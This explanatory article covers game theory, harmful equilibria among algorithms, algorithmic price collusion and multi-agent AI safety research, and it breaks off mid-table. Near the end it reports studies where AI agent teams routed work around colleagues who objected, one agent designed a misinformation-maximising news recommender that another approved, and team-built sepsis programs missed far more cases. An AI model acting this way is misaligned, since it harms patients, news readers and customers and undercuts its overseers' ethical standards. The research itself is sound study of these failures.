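# Changing the rules to escape harmful equilibria among interacting algorithms

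## Agents, payoffs and equilibria

A group of interacting algorithms can settle into a pattern of behaviour that harms its members or outsiders, even when each algorithm works as its designer intended. Pricing programs, advertising bidders, trading systems and AI assistants all interact with programs that serve other people, and each one's results depend on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, explains how these patterns form and why they persist. It also suggests changing the rules under which the programs interact, which can remedy the harm without altering the individual programs.

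An *agent* here is a program, or a person or firm using one, that chooses actions to pursue its own objective. Its *payoff* is what it gains or loses from an outcome, measured only by that objective. If a filling station's pricing program has the station's profit as its objective, higher bills for motorists reduce its payoff only through lost sales. A *game* consists of the agents, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions.

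An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. When every agent plays a best response to all the others, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, named after John Nash, who defined it in 1950. No agent can then gain by changing its own behaviour alone. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers an "announcement test", which checks whether any agent would want to reconsider if all of them announced their choices simultaneously. In an equilibrium, none would. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that agents may use *mixed* strategies, which choose among actions at random, as well as *pure* strategies, which pick a single action. An equilibrium may still be bad for every agent in it, because it only rules out gains from one agent changing alone.

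### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each cell below gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row, then the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other agent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is the best response either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because any chance of cooperating lowers an agent's expected payoff. The two agents earn 2 points in total when they could have earned 6. Games in which each agent does better by an action that makes the group worse off are called *social dilemmas*.

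Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood first ran the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, then added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Dresher and Flood's doubts had some basis, since Holt and Roth report that people in that experiment and in many later ones often managed some cooperation. But cooperation is not an equilibrium of this game because each player can gain by defecting, and the later experiments confirm that it is hard to sustain.

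The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. The payoffs are those in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001).

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here the best response depends on the other agent. Stag is best against stag (4 beats 3) and hare is best against hare (3 beats 0), so the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, and both agents prefer the same one. It is an example of a *coordination game*, in which each agent wants to match what the others do. Mutual benefit does not settle the matter, though. An agent that expects the other to hunt stag with probability *p* earns 4*p* on average from stag and a certain 3 from hare, so stag pays only if *p* is above three quarters. An agent with no idea what to expect,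 which treats the two possibilities as equally likely, hunts hare. (At exactly three quarters the agent is indifferent, which gives the game a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. It is fragile: the slightest shift in expectations tips the agents to one side or the other.)

Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something very like a stag hunt. Skyrms shows this with slightly different payoffs, but the argument also works with the ones above. Suppose there is a 60% chance after each round that the same two agents meet again, so they play 2.5 rounds on average. Each agent either always defects or plays what Skyrms calls Trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and defecting from then on. Two Trigger agents each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 on average. An agent that always defects against a Trigger agent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 6.5 on average.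 Trigger is therefore the best response to Trigger. But against an agent that always defects, a Trigger agent earns 1.5 and a constant defector earns 2.5, so universal defection is still an equilibrium. With these payoffs, the better equilibrium exists only if the chance of another round is at least one half.

Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Constant defection is then the only equilibrium that remains one from every point of the game onward, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Algorithms that meet thousands of times a day with no fixed end are closer to the open-ended case. This makes cooperation easier to sustain both where it is welcome and where it is harmful, as when competing sellers' programs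 keep prices high without any agreement.

### Reaching an equilibrium without understanding the game

Nash thought that players could reach an equilibrium without reasoning about best responses, so the concept can apply even to simple programs. In a part of his doctoral thesis that stayed largely unknown for decades, he imagined large populations playing a game repeatedly without knowing its structure or being able to reason in complex ways. The participants only learn from experience which actions bring higher payoffs. If their behaviour settles down, he argued, it settles at an equilibrium. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) discusses this part of the thesis.

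Modern learning algorithms fit this description well. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the most studied family. An algorithm's *regret* is the gap between its average payoff per round and the average it would have received by always playing the single best fixed action, given the same moves by everyone else. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the others do. A standard example is exponential weights, which keeps a weight for each action, raises it according to the payoff the action gave or would have given, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and *h*, and a suitably chosen learning rate, its expected regret per round after *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*).

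In the prisoner's dilemma, the learning rate for this rule can be set so that every 5 points double an action's weight. Whenever the other agent defects, defection scores 1 point more than cooperation, so the odds in favour of defecting grow by a factor of 2^(1/5), about 1.15. When the other agent cooperates, the gap is 2 points and the factor is about 1.32. Starting from even odds, the rule favours defection by at least 1,024 to 1 after fifty rounds, whatever the other agent does. The regret bound implies that no-regret learners in general also come to defect. Cooperating always scores at least 1 point less than defecting, so the share of rounds in which a learner cooperates cannot exceed its regret per round. For exponential weights, that limit is about 8% over 10,000 rounds, and it keeps falling with further play. Two such learners will therefore end in mutual defection, although neither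 has any representation of the other's payoffs.

In the stag hunt, the same rule can lead agents towards stag or hare, depending on where they start. Suppose every 4 points double a weight. A partner who hunts stag multiplies the odds of stag by 2^(1/4), and a partner who hunts hare divides them by 2^(3/4), so one round with a hare hunter cancels three with a stag hunter. Two agents that start at even odds move towards hare on average, while two otherwise identical agents that start out hunting stag nine times in ten move towards stag. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* simulated another very simple learning rule in games where no action is best against every opposing action. Those simulations also ended at one of the pure equilibria, and how often each equilibrium occurred depended on the structure of the game.

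The rule just described requires the payoffs that untried actions would have earned. Hartline shows that the agent can use estimates instead. It divides the payoff it received by the probability with which it had picked the action it took, and enters zero for all other actions. These estimates are correct on average, and regret still vanishes, but more slowly.

Regret is calculated with the other agents' past moves held fixed. A learner that looks back on a long run of cooperation with a Trigger agent will therefore calculate that constant defection would have earned 5 a round, even though the Trigger agent would have stopped cooperating after one round. Low regret is thus a modest standard of rationality, and a learner can meet it while missing the gains available through repeated play.

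The other concerns where no-regret play ends up, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. Imagine two agents that hunt stag together on odd days and hare together on even days. Each averages 3.5, better than always hunting hare (3) or always hunting stag (2), so neither has any regret. But if each agent tossed its own coin to choose between stag and hare, the other would do better to hunt hare every day, so the coin tosses are not a Nash equilibrium. Low regret does guarantee a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) defines as a pattern of joint play in which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. Foster and Young (2006) proved a stronger result in *Regret testing*, constructing simple rules that ignore the opponent's actions and payoffs but still bring play arbitrarily close to Nash behaviour in any finite two-person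 game. Germano and Lugosi modified the approach so that play converges to a Nash equilibrium in finite games generally. Neither result can guarantee speed in every game because, as Hartline points out, finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in the worst case.

### The price of anarchy

A common measure of the damage is the *price of anarchy*, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads connecting the same towns. The wide road always takes one minute, and the narrow road takes *x*/1,000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so in the worst equilibrium everyone takes it, for a total travel time of 1,000 minutes. An even split would give the lowest possible total, 750 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

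When a game has gains instead of costs, the ratio becomes the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. This gives 6/2 = 3 for the prisoner's dilemma and 8/6 = 4/3 for the stag hunt. The ratio does not show whether a better equilibrium exists. The stag hunt has one, which reaches the best achievable total, but the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not.

The measure applies to learning algorithms as well as perfectly rational players. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) cites earlier proofs that no-regret learners satisfy strong price-of-anarchy bounds in smooth games, a broad class. In those games, a designer can limit the possible damage without knowing which no-regret algorithm each agent runs.

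### Changing the agent or changing the game

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of a social dilemma among algorithms. An AI assistant can reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Each assistant serves its user well, but once enough people have one, the restaurants are fully booked in advance yet half empty in the evening, and anyone who tries to book a single table can't get one.

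A developer could instruct its assistant to hold only one table at a time. This is an *agent-level fix*, which changes the instructions, training or algorithm of individual agents but not the rules of their interaction. If the restaurants instead took a deposit for each reservation, that would be a *structural intervention*, which changes the rules but not the agents. The assistants would run the same code, but hoarding tables would no longer benefit them. Both kinds of change can alter an agent's payoffs, since payoffs are measured by the agent's own objective, and retraining it to care about other diners changes that objective. Such retraining is still an agent-level fix because it changes the agent rather than the rules.

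Structural interventions work by changing payoffs, disclosure, timing or connections. *Payoff design* changes rewards, penalties or ranking rules so that agents do better by behaving differently, as the deposit does. A *disclosure rule* governs what agents or their customers may observe, about whom and when; it might let a restaurant see how many other tables the same diner holds that evening. Timing rules set when agents may act and how fast they can react to one another, for instance by releasing all of a week's tables in one batch so that the quickest assistant has no advantage. Rules about connections determine which agents deal with each other and how much they share, for example whether they use the same booking platform or underlying model. Timing and connections both affect *coupling*, the degree to which one agent's behaviour depends on another's.

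Changing a rule does not always change the equilibrium. Holt and Roth describe the American market for law clerks, in which judges tried to hire just before their rivals until they were making offers two years in advance, based on first-year grades. The judges agreed to stop hiring for a year, until September 2003. Holt and Roth expected this to fall short because a judge would still gain by moving early once hiring resumed. Hospitals had solved the same problem with a clearinghouse that matches ranked lists of applicants and posts. It is designed so that an applicant's best response is to take part and rank posts honestly.

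### Interaction as a safety problem

AI safety researchers have mostly studied whether a single system does what its developer or user wants. A smaller body of work, including Manheim's 2019 catalogue of multi-agent failures and a 2020 agenda for "cooperative AI" by Dafoe and others, covers what happens when many such systems interact. Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, brought this earlier work together in 2025. Their central observation is that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between agents whose users want different things.

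*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by the agents' incentives. *Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. In one of the paper's experiments, two language models directed cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One model had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair, each following its own convention, blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. *Conflict* is failure to cooperate when goals differ, which includes wars, depleted fisheries and the prisoner's dilemma. *Collusion* is cooperation where it is unwanted, as in markets. The stag hunt is hard to classify as either miscoordination or conflict, because the hunters agree on the best outcome but not on how to rank the rest.

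Seven risk factors can bring about any of these failure modes: private information, network effects, selection pressures on which agents survive, destabilising feedback, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or capabilities that emerge only in the group, and security vulnerabilities specific to multi-agent systems. Hammond and colleagues doubt remedies that depend on changing every agent's objectives or giving all agents the same learning algorithm, because independent, self-interested developers have little reason to adopt them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) go further. They propose also asking which environments make compliance an agent's best response, in addition to the usual question of which prompts and training methods produce compliant behaviour.

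## What makes an equilibrium harmful

An equilibrium is harmful when another feasible outcome would leave the agents, or people outside the interaction, better off. An outcome is feasible if the agents could bring it about with actions they already have, even if none of them has a reason to. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is feasible, and so is a competitive price in a market where every seller charges more. Harmful equilibria can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another or may make it worse.

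In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. Better information won't help, because an agent that understood the whole game would still defect. Avoiding this outcome requires changing either the game or the agents' objectives.

In the stag hunt, agents who all hunt hare have failed to reach a better equilibrium, in which they all hunt stag. They can reach it without new payoffs if each has a reason to expect the others to switch. After the switch, each will keep hunting stag without further prompting.

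When sellers collude, the outcome benefits the agents but harms buyers, who aren't players in the game. Helping the agents coordinate would make this harm worse, even though it would help agents who are stuck hunting hare in a stag hunt.

Some harmful behaviour never settles into an equilibrium. Suppose two sellers have no costs and can each serve 6 of a market's 10 customers, all of whom will pay up to €10. Customers go to the cheaper seller first, and the sellers take turns responding to each other's price. Undercutting a price *p* by a cent wins six customers and earns about 6*p*. Charging €10 wins only the four customers the cheaper rival cannot serve, and earns €40. Undercutting earns more until the price reaches €6.67, when one seller returns to €10 and the undercutting starts again, so no pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium. Cascades instead move prices in one direction, because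 each sale lowers a price and triggers the next sale. This happened in the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) list price cycles and chaotic prices among the possible results of automated pricing, but found no comprehensive theory of when to expect them.

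### Braess's paradox

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow down every driver. One unit of traffic, made up of many drivers, travels between two towns. The northern route starts on a narrow road, where the travel time *x* equals the share of traffic on it, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 1. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes ½ + 1 = 1.5.

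Now a planner opens a link that takes no time to cross, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so a driver can use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. As long as anyone stays on the northern route, the southern narrow road carries less than the full traffic and takes less than 1, so that driver would save time by crossing the link. The same holds for anyone on the southern route. In the only equilibrium, everyone crosses the link, both narrow roads carry all the traffic, and every trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

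| | Time on the northern or southern route | Time over the link |
|---|---|---|
| Link closed | 1.5 | – |
| Link open, everyone uses it | 2 | 2 |
| Link open, nobody uses it | 1.5 | 1 |

A driver who goes back to an old route alone still takes 2, so no one can repair the damage alone. If a tenth of the drivers return to the northern route and a tenth to the southern, each narrow road carries 0.9 of the traffic. These volunteers then take 1.9 and everyone else takes 1.8. Everyone gains, but the volunteers gain least, and each would save time by going back to the link. If everybody gave up the link, the average would fall to 1.5, the lowest possible on this network, but the first driver to return to the link would take only 1. A navigation program that finds its user the fastest route is working correctly here. Closing the link restores the old times because it removes the option that makes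 the better outcome unstable.

### How pricing algorithms reach high prices

Pricing algorithms are harder to place among these cases. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products, each with a unit cost of 1. If the sellers competed only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Each seller chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, sees what both charged in the previous period, and has no information about demand or its rival's program.

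Both sellers run Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a table of estimated values. The table has a row for each pair of prices that the sellers might have charged in the previous period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price the seller might charge now, which makes 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the seller revises only the entry it has just used. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the rule was:

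new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × highest value in the next row)

The last term adjusts a price's value for its later consequences. If a price cut earns a good profit today but leads to a row where every entry is low, the value of the cut falls.

A seller that always picked the price with the highest value in its table would never learn about the other prices, so the program also picks prices at random, with a probability that fades over time. In the same experiment, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. Early on, low prices look best because the rival is pricing mostly at random, so a high price can't earn more by getting the rival to cooperate. As the random choices fade, each seller's price comes to depend on what both charged before. According to Calvano and colleagues, the values in the tables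 then start to reflect that a price cut leads to a spell of low prices, while a high price leads to more high prices. The sellers typically stop changing their strategies after several hundred thousand periods.

Across a wide range of learning settings, the sellers ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competing sellers. The figure was 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three sellers, and 56% with four.

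To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers stopped the programs from learning any further and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then rose back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3% to 4%. The rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both prices fell below the price the first seller had been forced to set, which fits a punishment better than a gradual return to the original prices. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits.

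Prices ended up alternating between two levels in 24% of sessions and running through longer cycles in 12%. Changing prices can still be part of an equilibrium, because the strategy that produces them may be fixed and may be a best response. By Calvano and colleagues' test, 29% of the two-step cycles were equilibria, but under 3% of the longer ones were.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations around 2017, when pricing software became widely available to them. Germany publishes station prices but not who uses the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four markers changed abruptly within four weeks: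 the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software might differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasts should have raised a local monopolist's margins too.

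The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. Ershov gave 30% in a 2024 webinar for MSI, a marketing research institute. The often-quoted 28% comes from a working paper by Assad and refers to markets with two stations.

After adopting a pricing program, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. That fits retaliation, but it would also fit a price-matching rule that the vendor had written into the program. Nobody outside the firms knows which program each station used. If competitors bought the same one, the vendor may have coordinated their prices, and learning by separate programs would not be the cause.

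### Punishment or incomplete learning

The high prices in the simulations have two possible explanations. Either the sellers have learned to punish undercutting, which makes it unprofitable, or undercutting would be profitable but they haven't learned that. Economists call the first genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. Customers overpay in both cases, but only genuine collusion is an equilibrium.

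Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market and found the same drop and recovery in prices after a forced cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 pairs the rival again cut its price before both returned. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as cooperation that restarts after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return does not show whether there is a threat, because prices would return from any situation.

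That argument is not conclusive because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept, a punishment strategy can legitimately respond to any departure from the usual prices, including a rise. Their calculation of profits is stronger evidence. A seller that cuts its price for one period and then returns to its usual strategy loses money, but it could instead plan a sequence of prices around its rival's known reactions. They computed the best such plan for every seller, and it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already playing best responses to each other in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The average gain was smaller, at 10.4%, in five further pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable by Calvano and colleagues' own criterion.

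Almost none of these pairs was in equilibrium by the definition used here. Prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped experimenting before they found anything better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest the term *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each agent's beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but its beliefs about what would happen otherwise are untested.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that incomplete learning can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose every value in both sellers' tables starts at zero, and both sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. That price earns a profit, so its value rises above zero, while the values of untried prices stay at zero. Both sellers therefore keep charging the high price after experimentation ends. The proof gives a lower bound on the probability of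 this happening but does not show that it is common, and the same mechanism can also keep sellers at the competitive price. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the finished table contains a real punishment strategy, so their theory allows high prices to result from either incomplete learning or punishment.

The best recent case for learned punishment is Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). One practical objection to the original simulations was that the algorithms learned too slowly. German fuel stations change prices about once an hour, and at that rate a million periods would take 114 years. Frick used a more modern algorithm, which uses neural networks and updates its estimates for neighbouring prices together. It could reach high prices supported by punishment within about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly price changes. In 36% of tests,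 a one-period price cut was unprofitable, and a brief punishment followed before prices climbed back. In the other tests, the cut was profitable, but the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent.

Those results are weaker evidence of punishment than they seem. The share of unprofitable cuts was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from cutting them, so passing the test does not by itself indicate punishment. Frick also tested only one-period cuts, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found unprofitable even in pairs where a longer plan was very profitable. However, in the pair of strategies that Frick mapped in detail, prices recovered after small cuts but stayed near the competitive level after large ones. The simpler programs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rarely behaved this way.

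Incomplete learning now looks like the better explanation of how Q-learning behaves in this standard market. The question is still open for newer algorithms, and real pricing software may use neither Q-learning nor these newer methods. Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that firms rely on Q-learning.

### Why the mechanism decides the remedy

If fear of retaliation keeps prices up, a regulator can weaken it by making rivals' prices harder to see or slower to respond to. The same rule may do nothing if prices are high because sellers have not learned enough about demand. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studied sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and ignore competitors' prices, so they cannot punish anyone. Their prices became competitive when they kept experimenting enough, but otherwise settled at levels that depended on chance, some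 near the competitive price and some near the collusive one. Sellers that included rivals' prices in their estimates earned more than sellers that ignored them, and prices also became competitive when every seller included them. Hiding prices could therefore deprive sellers of information that would have corrected their estimates.

A lack of memory does not reliably prevent high prices either. Calvano and colleagues' sellers priced almost competitively without memory, but *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes other conditions in which Q-learning programs without memory still produce spurious collusion. Programs that also estimate what untried prices would have earned can avoid this.

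Another possibility is to break up the pairs, since what sellers learn is specific to the rival they learned it with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs and didn't let them learn further, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. But in an earlier study by Calvano and colleagues, re-matched sellers kept learning, and their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. Repeated disruption was more effective. When a competitor entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the profit gain fell below 60% and fewer than a tenth of sessions reached an equilibrium, though prices were still well above the competitive level.

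A seemingly simpler rule would forbid pricing programs from exchanging information, even implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that recent laws in California and New York tend toward such a rule, and that it would prohibit good learning along with collusion. They prove that for a broad class of learners there are games in which the history of play always contains information a player can profitably use, even if each learner sees only its own payoffs. Banning all implicit exchange would therefore rule out programs that make full use of their own experience, including some that compete rather than collude.

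Regulators can also act on the prices themselves without explaining how the programs set them, but they need a benchmark for what the prices should have been.

### Harm to whom

In Braess's network every driver loses half a unit of time, so the equilibrium is harmful by any reasonable standard. Usually, different standards give different answers. In the two-road example used earlier to explain the price of anarchy, splitting the drivers evenly would save 250 minutes in total, but all of the saving would go to the 500 who stay on the narrow road. The equilibrium is therefore harmful when judged by total welfare, but not when judged by the position of the worst-off driver, because someone takes a full minute either way.

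With pricing algorithms, the choice of standard matters more. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the demand formula implies that a rise from the competitive price to 1.78, a typical result, increases the sellers' combined profit by about 45%. It reduces the customers' surplus, the value they place on their purchases minus what they pay, by about 38%. Total welfare, the sum of the two, falls by only about 6%, because most of what customers lose goes to the sellers and the only net loss comes from lost sales. The price rise would therefore seem much more serious to a regulator that looked at customers' surplus than to one that looked only at total welfare.

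If only the agents' losses counted, sellers that meet once would be in a social dilemma in which the competitive price is the harmful equilibrium and collusion is the escape. The price of anarchy can also make competition look harmful if its total leaves out the customers. One therefore has to decide whose losses count, and whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss, before calling an equilibrium harmful.

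| What is happening | How to recognise it | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The only equilibrium is bad | Every agent would return to its old behaviour after a joint switch | Change payoffs or remove an action |
| A better equilibrium exists | Agents would keep to the better behaviour once enough of them had switched | Shift expectations, or move many agents at once |
| Agents gain and outsiders lose, with punishment | Even the best long-run plan for undercutting does not pay | Make retaliation harder or slower, or penalise the outcome |
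| Agents gain and outsiders lose, through incomplete learning | Undercutting would pay, but no agent tries it | Prompt more experimentation, improve the learning rule, or keep disrupting the pairing |
| Behaviour cycles or cascades | Each response gives another agent a reason to change | Slow reactions or loosen the coupling |

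## Why correcting agents one at a time often fails, and when it works

The usual response to a harmful program is to correct it. Developers retrain it or rewrite its instructions, then test it again. There is a general argument that such agent-level fixes will disappoint when the harm comes from an equilibrium:

1. The harm depends on what the agents do jointly.
2. A change in one agent barely reduces it.
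3. Rivals exploit or displace an agent that bears the cost of restraint.
4. Tests of an agent on its own do not predict its behaviour in a group.

Each of these premises holds only in some systems, and each creates a different difficulty. If correcting one agent barely helps, somebody has to correct many. If restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage, the corrected agents will lose ground to the rest. If testing an agent alone gives misleading results, nobody can tell in advance whether a correction will work.

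### How much one agent can change

Each navigation program in Braess's network works correctly, but together they delay everyone. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that once other agents adapt to what a system does, good results are a property of all the agents together rather than of any one agent's policy. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that individually aligned systems can form harmful collectives, and that even an aligned collective can do harm once people and institutions react to it.

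Both are position papers, and there are clear exceptions. An assistant that leaks its user's passwords does harm whatever other agents do. Individual agents can also be flawed when the harm comes from several agents together. For example, two Q-learning sellers may keep prices high because neither has found a profitable price cut. Their learning rule is poor, and either seller could earn more with a better one.

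How much a lone change achieves depends on the game. Suppose 1,000 drivers use the link in Braess's network and one of them goes back to the northern route. That driver's trip still takes 2 units of time, and the other 999 drivers each save a thousandth of a unit. The total saving is about 1 unit, compared with the 500 that closing the link would save. Each further volunteer adds to the saving. But in a stag hunt, a lone switch to stag achieves nothing unless it changes what the others expect.

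In small markets, one agent can matter a great deal. Assad and colleagues' results for German petrol stations suggest that, in markets with two or three stations, one station without pricing software was enough to keep margins down.

### Whether restraint survives

In a large population whose members meet at random and play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 1 + 4*x*, where *x* is the share who cooperate. The defector earns 1 + *x* more, so its advantage is greatest when nearly everyone else cooperates. If users move to whichever assistant does better for them, or developers copy the most successful one, the cooperators will disappear however many there were at the start.

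In the stag hunt, by contrast, competition favours stag hunters when they make up more than three quarters of the population and works against them when they make up less. Whether restraint survives can therefore depend on how many agents change at once.

Telling an agent to avoid a harmful strategy does not remove its incentive to use it. Pierucci and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts did not reliably stop it. But some forms of restraint do not hurt the agent's own results, or even improve them, and these can spread without enforcement.

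### Teams of AI agents that share a goal

Developers usually test a model against fixed tasks. Trivedi and colleagues point out that other agents, unlike a benchmark, adapt when the model changes. The best evidence on whether results from testing a model alone hold in groups comes from teams of language models working for the same client.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single model and to teams of agents running on that model. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals, such as one for a regional bank seeking higher profits, in situations where US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. The other two asked for software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goals better but departed further from the ethical standards used to score the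 work. For the proposals, those standards came from the principles Anthropic publishes for its models.

The single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of this gap came from its willingness to refuse, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed every refusal. A language model did the scoring, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals. The human raters found a smaller gap in the same direction.

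The transcripts show how the teams came to disregard ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. When other agents objected or refused to take part, their colleagues stopped emailing them and sent the drafts to agents who were still participating. One agent's restraint therefore affected who did the work more than what the team produced. In one software run, an agent devised a news recommender that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had itself written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the plan without comment.

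Better models did help. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between the single agent and the team, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a medical software task. In the news task, the gap stayed at 0.14 because the single agent and the team both improved by 0.21. Training individual agents therefore raised the teams' scores in all three settings.

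#### One manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built on this work to find out why the gap arises and what closes it. In their main experiment, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents learn from 400 patient records, and the researchers test the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case is fatal.

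The instructions tell the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program can do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget allows only 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases if it stayed within that limit. The agents therefore have to decide which goal to relax.

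In one condition, a single agent did the whole task. In the other, a manager divided it into eight parts and gave each to a coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five), 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

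Several obvious fixes did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had separate reviewers check each coder's work, then had the coders review one another, then had the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. In other versions, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety, or told coders to report any concern to the manager. A group chat helped with two of the models, but not consistently.

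Two measures did better. In one, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system and gave them to every coder. In the other, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and authorized to change any part of it. The table shows each arrangement's increase over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points.

| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent |
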